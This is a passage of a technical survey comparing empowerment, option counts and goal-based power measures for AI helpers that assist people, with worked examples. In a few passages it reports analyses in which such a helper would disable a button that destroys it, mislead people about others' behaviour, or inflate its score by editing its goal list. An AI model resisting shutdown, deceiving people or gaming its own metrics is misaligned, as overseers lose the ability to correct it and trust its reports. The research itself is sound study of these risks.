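A standard formula shows how much depends on the assumption of Du and colleagues that noise is equal in all states. If the outcomes follow a bell curve with total variance $V$, of which independent bell-shaped noise contributes $\sigma^2$, then the information that the actions carry about the outcome is

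$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{V}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs between states, the total variance and the information may rank them differently. A state with a total variance of 100 and a noise variance of 25 gives 1 bit, while a state with a total variance of 50 and a noise variance of 1 gives 2.82 bits. A helper that maximised total variance would choose the first state, which gives less influence. Even with equal noise, doubling the total variance adds only half a bit, so a helper rewarded for variance would accept gambles that a helper rewarded for information would refuse.

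### Reachable without the agent's influence

The noise in an agent's moves may come from other agents, including the helper. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss this harm, because others' efforts may keep a state accessible when the agent's own actions no longer decide whether it gets there. They illustrate this with a diagram in which a bystander's different actions lead to different states under a reference helper but to the same state under a trained one.

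Partial losses are even harder to detect. Suppose a bystander uses a lift between two floors, pressing each button half the time. The lift always obeyed the button until the helper reprogrammed it to go to the wrong floor one time in four. The bystander can still reach both floors and still ends up on each half the time, so its discrete choice stays at 2 and its entropic choice at 1 bit. But its empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.19. If the lift obeyed the button only half the time, empowerment would be 0 and the other two scores would still be unchanged.

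The argument applies fully to measures that record only whether a state is accessible. Yang and colleagues also direct it at attainable utility preservation, which tracks the helper's ability to pursue extra goals. An average of attainable value over the bystander's goals would fall, because a bystander who wants a particular floor now gets there 75 per cent of the time instead of always.

A helper could also detect the change by recording which buttons the bystander presses, as well as where it goes, and checking how well the button predicts the floor. This measures influence only if the bystander varies its choices and isn't reacting to some sign of where the lift is already going. If the bystander comes to prefer one floor, its effective empowerment can fall even though the buttons work as well as ever.

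### What each measure needs

The measures that need the least information are the ones that can't distinguish an agent's influence from chance or other agents' actions. The table includes effective empowerment and empowerment for comparison.

| Measure | What it needs | What misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | Observed movements or a simulator, but no record of actions | Noise, states that others bring about, very unlikely states, near-identical states |
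| Entropic choice | Observed movements in enough quantity to estimate probabilities, with the helper's actions held fixed | Noise from the environment or bystanders, an agent with a clear preference |
| Immediate choice, from the next action | A model of the agent's policy and its set of actions | Actions that have no effect or the same effect, indecision |
| Outcome variance | A simulator, the agent's set of actions and a meaningful distance between states | Noise that differs between states, the unit of distance, options near the average |
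| Average attainable value | A goal family with probabilities, and a model of how well the agent would pursue each goal | Goals missing from the family, rewards on different scales, an overestimate of the agent's skill |
| Effective empowerment | Records of the agent's actions and of later states | An agent with a clear preference, actions that react to signs of the outcome |
| Empowerment | The agent's set of actions and a simulator or model of the environment | A badly chosen horizon, the agent's ability to react if action sequences are fixed in advance, influence that serves no goal |

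## Do more empowerment or more options mean that more goals can be attained?

The last section judged option counts by how well they agree with empowerment. But empowerment is itself a stand-in for what an assisted agent ultimately needs, which is to attain its goals, and the definition of empowerment doesn't mention goals. Two papers from 2026 compare empowerment with a measure that does take goals into account. Together they show that an agent able to attain many different goals must have a certain amount of empowerment, but an agent can have a great deal of empowerment and many options and still be unable to attain anything it might want.

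### Power as the ability to attain goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham treat a goal $g$ as a set of states in which a person has what they want. The person's capability for that goal in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ and } s \text{ is not in } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

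In the expectation, the person acts as someone pursuing $g$ would, mistakes included, while the helper follows the same policy whatever $g$ is. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. Suppose an apple is two steps away. The first step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the second always succeeds, and a failure ends the attempt. With $\gamma = 0.9$, capability is 0.9 one step from the apple and $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$ at the start.

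Power combines the capabilities for all goals in the family:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

If the person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, power is $\log_2 k$ bits. Goals that the person attains only some of the time add less to the sum. Some of the helpers described earlier average attainable value over sampled goals, which is similar but has an exponent of 1 and no logarithm.

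Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for power from seven axioms, which narrow it down step by step:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are. It rises with every capability, adding an unattainable goal leaves it unchanged, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect how they compare. These four axioms make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
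- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Each term must then grow faster and faster as capability rises.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which of two states gives more power. This makes each term a power of capability, $C^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1.
- When a person faces two unconnected situations at once, the powers add up. Only a logarithm of the sum does this.

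Their axioms for capability allow a wider choice of formulas. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the plain discounted expectation because it is the simplest formula that satisfies these axioms.

The axiom about moving capability is the most questionable. Suppose a person has a 60 per cent chance of attaining one goal and a 40 per cent chance of attaining another. With an exponent of 2, a helper that changes these chances to 90 and 10 per cent raises the person's power from −0.94 to −0.29 bits. The average chance stays at 50 per cent, but if the person wants the second goal, their chance of attaining it falls by three quarters. Heitzig and Potham require the opposite across different people, so their helper prefers to give power to whoever has less of it.

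### Comparison with empowerment in a single step

Power and empowerment are easiest to compare when a person acts once and each possible outcome is a goal. If the person always picks the best action for their goal and the exponent is 1, Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as high as empowerment. For larger exponents, they prove that power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[\, I(A;S') - (\zeta-1)\,H(S' \mid A) \,\big],$$

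which is empowerment with a penalty for noise. The table applies both measures to four outcomes, leaving out discounting. The person's actions are equally frequent in the column for entropic choice, and all figures are in bits.

| Case | Entropic choice | Empowerment | Power, exponent 1 | Power, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, each with its own certain outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
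| The same, but 10% of actions slip to one of the other outcomes | 2 | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| Two actions, each leading at random to one of two outcomes of its own | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every action leads at random to any of the four | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Entropic choice stays the same as control shifts from the person to chance, because it counts noise as choice. Power with an exponent of 2 ranges from 2 bits, when the person decides everything, to −2 bits, when chance does. Heitzig and Potham give this symmetry as their main reason for setting the exponent to 2. Power is 0 if one outcome is certain whatever the person does.

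With an exponent of 1, then, a person always has at least as many bits of power as of empowerment. But more empowerment doesn't always bring more power. Someone who can reach three of the four outcomes with certainty has more empowerment than the person who slips (1.58 bits against 1.37) but less power (1.58 bits against 1.85). The lower bound on power also holds only if every outcome is a possible goal and the person makes no mistakes.

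### When a longer menu gives less power

Dropping the second condition changes the advice for a helper that offers a person a menu. Suppose the menu has $k$ items, each of which attains a different goal. The person is most likely to pick the item they want, but sometimes picks another:

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At 0 they pick at random, and as it grows they approach perfect choice. Power is now $\log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 C$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best menu size:

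$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Empowerment, in bits | Chance of getting the wanted item | Power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 17% | 1.51 |

A helper that maximises empowerment would keep adding items, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. A helper that maximises a plain sum or average of capabilities would also keep adding them. With an exponent of 1, the sum is $kC$, which keeps rising towards $e^{\beta}$, or about 20, as the menu grows. The limit on the menu's length therefore comes from both the exponent and the person's mistakes.

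A menu of nineteen items is still long for someone who gets the wrong one almost half the time. A person whose goal was already among the first five would be much better off with only those five. The extra items help in the formula because the helper doesn't know the goal, and people can attain fewer of the possible goals with a short menu.

Mistakes also give the helper a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a person wants one of two things done but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it, and has to start again if the answers don't match. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the highest capability, 0.964, if the helper asks once, compared with 0.891 if it obeys immediately and 0.958 if it asks twice.

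There is little evidence from trained helpers. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained one on an earlier version of the measure in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a simulated human from the cell it wanted to reach. The helper's goal family consisted of all the open cells. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. A helper that counted reachable cells would also have a reason to open that door, so the test doesn't show that a goal-based score is better than a count of reachable cells.

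### From attained goals to empowerment

Over several steps, the relation between power and empowerment runs through a third quantity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If $G$ is the goal, which the observer takes to be equally likely to be any of $N$ candidates, and $\xi$ is the whole path of states, goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi \mid s)$. It can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits. They prove that

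$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment, $I(A \to \xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the path, and $B$ is a floor that depends on power.

The last inequality is the multi-step version of the earlier one between effective empowerment and empowerment. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than about the actions. The difference between the two sides of the middle inequality is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of wandering at random. The difference is zero if the goal fully determines how the person acts in each situation.

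The floor comes from a guessing game. Suppose no path can satisfy two goals at once. An observer who sees a path guesses the goal that it satisfies, or a fixed default if it satisfies none. The more often people attain their goals, the more often this guess is right, and its error rate is at most

$$e = 1 - \frac{2^{W(s)}}{N}.$$

A standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the error rate into information. An observer who errs with probability $e$ is uncertain about whether the guess is right, which is worth $h(e)$ bits, the entropy of a coin with that bias. When the guess is wrong, up to $\log_2(N-1)$ bits of uncertainty about the true goal remain. The observer must therefore have learned at least

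$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

or 0 if $e$ is no better than random guessing.

The quantities in the chain are all equal for the agent in the table that slips 10 per cent of the time. It attains each of its four goals 90 per cent of the time, so with an exponent of 1 the error rate is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits, the same as its goal revelation and its empowerment. If an agent can attain each of four goals with certainty, the floor is 2 bits, so its empowerment must be at least 2 bits.

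### Nine bits of useless control

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that the quantities lower in the chain are also high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person standing in a hub that has a board of seven switches and leads to four rooms. The person's goal is to be in one of the four rooms. At each of three steps, they can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The helper can choose between two settings, one where the switches work but the rooms are shut, and one where the rooms are open but the switches don't respond.

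When the switches work, the person can flip one of seven switches or leave the board alone at each step. With three steps, this gives $8^3 = 512$ paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. When the rooms are open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, even though the person can then attain none of the four goals and could attain any of them if the rooms were open.

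Counting options leads to the same mistake. After three steps, the person can have flipped none, one, two or three of the seven switches, so the board can be in $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ states. With the rooms open, the person can be in the hub or in one of four rooms, which makes 5 states. The table also gives the entropy measures for a person who picks among all 12 actions at random.

| Score | Switches work, rooms shut | Rooms open, switches dead |
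|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, over whole paths | 9.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, over final states only | 6.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Discrete choice | 64 | 5 |
| Entropic choice of a random person | 5.11 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Entropy of a random person's next action | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Average capability | 0 | 1 |

A longer horizon stopped the helper from blocking the passage in the dead-end grid, but it makes the mistake worse here. Each extra step adds 3 bits for the switches, so over ten steps they give 30 bits, while the rooms give 5.36. The mistake also occurs with small boards. Over three steps, empowerment already favours a board with two switches, and discrete choice favours a board with three.

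The example works only if the switches are worthless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that this is typical, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world. People care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the goal family also contained each of the 64 switch patterns, power would favour the board too. The helper needs to know how likely the person's goal is to involve the switches. Since either setting makes its own goals fully attainable, the helper should open the rooms whenever the person is more likely to want a room than a pattern, however many patterns there are.

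Ruiz-Serra and colleagues direct this criticism at all the goal-free helpers, but it applies only partly to the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which uses effective empowerment. This measure depends on what the person does. Someone who keeps trying the doors has no effective empowerment while the rooms are shut, and 2 bits, averaged over the four goals, once the rooms are open. But the ranking is wrong again if the person gives up on the doors and idly flips switches, because the flipping counts as influence.

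### An interface that delivers the wrong goal

Goal revelation ranks the two settings correctly but has its own fault. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The working interface delivers the person's goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. The scrambled interface is identical except that it delivers the other goal.

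| Interface | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows how each interface works can identify the goal equally well with either, because a person who always gets the opposite of what they want reveals their goal just as clearly. Both interfaces also have 0.9 bits of empowerment and the same number of possible outcomes. Any score that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal is therefore the same for both.

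The example assumes that the person keeps acting as if the interface worked. Anyone who notices the swap can press the other button and recover a capability of 0.9, so empowerment correctly measures what the person could achieve if they understood the interface. The gap matters more when the mapping is large or keeps changing. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, earlier researchers working on assistive interfaces noticed that shuffling a user's key bindings leaves the information from commands to outcomes unchanged. Those researchers added a term to the objective that relies on users giving noisier commands when an interface makes no sense to them. Capability needs no such term if the helper's model of the person includes the person's beliefs about the interface.

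### How often the scores agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both examples to break a link in the chain. To see how the quantities relate in less contrived cases, they also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, each with randomly chosen probabilities of leading to five outcomes. All five outcomes are possible goals, and the person always takes the best action for their goal.

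The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The table shows how closely the scores' rankings of the states matched. The rank correlation is the share of pairs of states that two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Scores compared | Mean rank correlation | Environments with the same best state |
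|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The floor ranks these states in the same order as power does, so the last row compares empowerment with the ability to attain goals. A correlation of 0.581 means that the two measures ranked about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

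Two unrelated scores would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken to a coin flip is far above chance. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. A helper that picked states by the wrong score would usually have lost little.

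However, the simulation leaves out both faults from the examples. Every outcome is a goal, so no influence is useless, and nothing is scrambled. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Discrete choice would have been useless in these environments, because every outcome has some probability in every state, so the count is always five.

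### Who chooses the goals?

A score based on capability avoids the useless switches only because someone has left them out of the goal family. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal family can distort the score when it lists some goals in many more variations than others, or when some goals are much broader. Their axioms make this worse because they don't let power depend on which goals are attainable, so the only way to give a goal more weight is to list it more often. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead weight each goal by its probability and update the probabilities as the helper observes the person, but this would bring back some of the goal inference that these methods are meant to avoid.

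A helper that can influence its own list of goals may also raise its score by changing the list instead of helping the person. Suppose a person can attain two goals with certainty and two harder ones with a capability of 0.2. With an exponent of 2, power is 1.06 bits. If the list splits each easy goal into two variants, such as tea in a blue cup and tea in a white cup, power rises to 2.03 bits although the person can do nothing new. A helper scored on average capability could also drop the two hard goals from the list, which would raise the average from 0.6 to 1.

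This could happen without deliberate tampering. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal families from what language models have learned about people, but they warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate goal sets and lead to wishful thinking. Neither they nor Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report an experiment in which a helper does this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion paper on how a helper can game its goal family and how a different architecture could prevent this, but they do not appear to have published the paper by early December 2026.

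Fixing the list by rule would also stop anyone from tampering with it. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose making every state a goal or, where several routes lead to the same state, every possible continuation from the present. This removes the designers' choice, but the useless switches count again. If we ignore discounting and assume that entering a room ends the episode, the rule gives 9.2 bits for the board and 4.0 bits for the rooms, so the helper again shuts the rooms.

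### The need for a model of the person

Capability also depends on how a person would pursue goals they may not have, so the helper needs a model of human behaviour. The example model in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes how often a person acts out of habit, what those habits are, how rational the person is otherwise, and what they expect other people to do. Errors in such a model can reduce the person's power. If the helper in the menu example believes that $\beta$ is 5 when it is really 3, it offers about 147 items instead of 19. The person then gets the item they want 12 per cent of the time, and power falls from 2.40 to 1.10 bits.

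A helper that cares about what people manage to do has reasons to change their beliefs as well as their surroundings. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false expectations helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently end its help. In one of their calculations, where the helper adds 10 bits to a person's 90, it leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

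Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a check that needs no model of the person, only records of what people were trying to do and whether they succeeded. Let $\bar P$ be the share of attempts that attain the intended goal, and $\bar K$ the average number of goals that a path satisfies, intended or not. Goal revelation is then at least

$$\bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2 \frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

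This bound also works for goals that overlap. If there are four possible goals, people succeed 90 per cent of the time and each path satisfies 1.2 goals on average, the bound is 1.15 bits. But it can be positive even when the system reliably keeps people from getting what they want. If they always get one of the other three goals instead, the bound is 0.42 bits. Anyone using the check therefore also has to look at the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check for monitoring deployed systems but advise against using it as a reward, because a system rewarded on its own measurements would corrupt them.

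### What speaks for leaving goals out

A helper that doesn't use a goal family can't game one, and it can't neglect a goal just because nobody listed it. If the person at the board turned out to want a particular pattern of switches, the helper with only four rooms on its list would fail them.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* also describes a theorem that supports goal-free measures. If rewards are spread uniformly over states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward an agent earns. The switch board doesn't contradict this, because under that assumption most rewards would depend on the switches. The dispute is therefore about how goals are distributed. Empowerment is a good guide when people might want almost any distinguishable outcome, but a poor one when many outcomes differ only in ways that nobody cares about.

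The experiments in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* are close to the favourable case. Language-model agents played text versions of a gridworld and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, and the researchers drew the goals at random from the possible positions. When the researchers added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and their average reward also fell. The results show that agents with more influence also tend to attain more goals. But because these agents were acting for themselves, the results don't show that a helper who increased an agent's influence would cause it to attain more goals.

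The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues more broadly from instrumental convergence that a long-lived animal can't plan directly for reproduction, which is about $10^{11}$ neural clock cycles away at birth, but can pursue empowerment, which is useful for nearly any final goal. This is a good reason to expect agents to seek influence over things that matter to their goals, such as food, tools and allies. An agent pursuing a goal chooses which influence to acquire and would ignore the switch board. A helper that maximises someone else's empowerment doesn't choose this way, and may supply whichever kind of influence adds the most bits.
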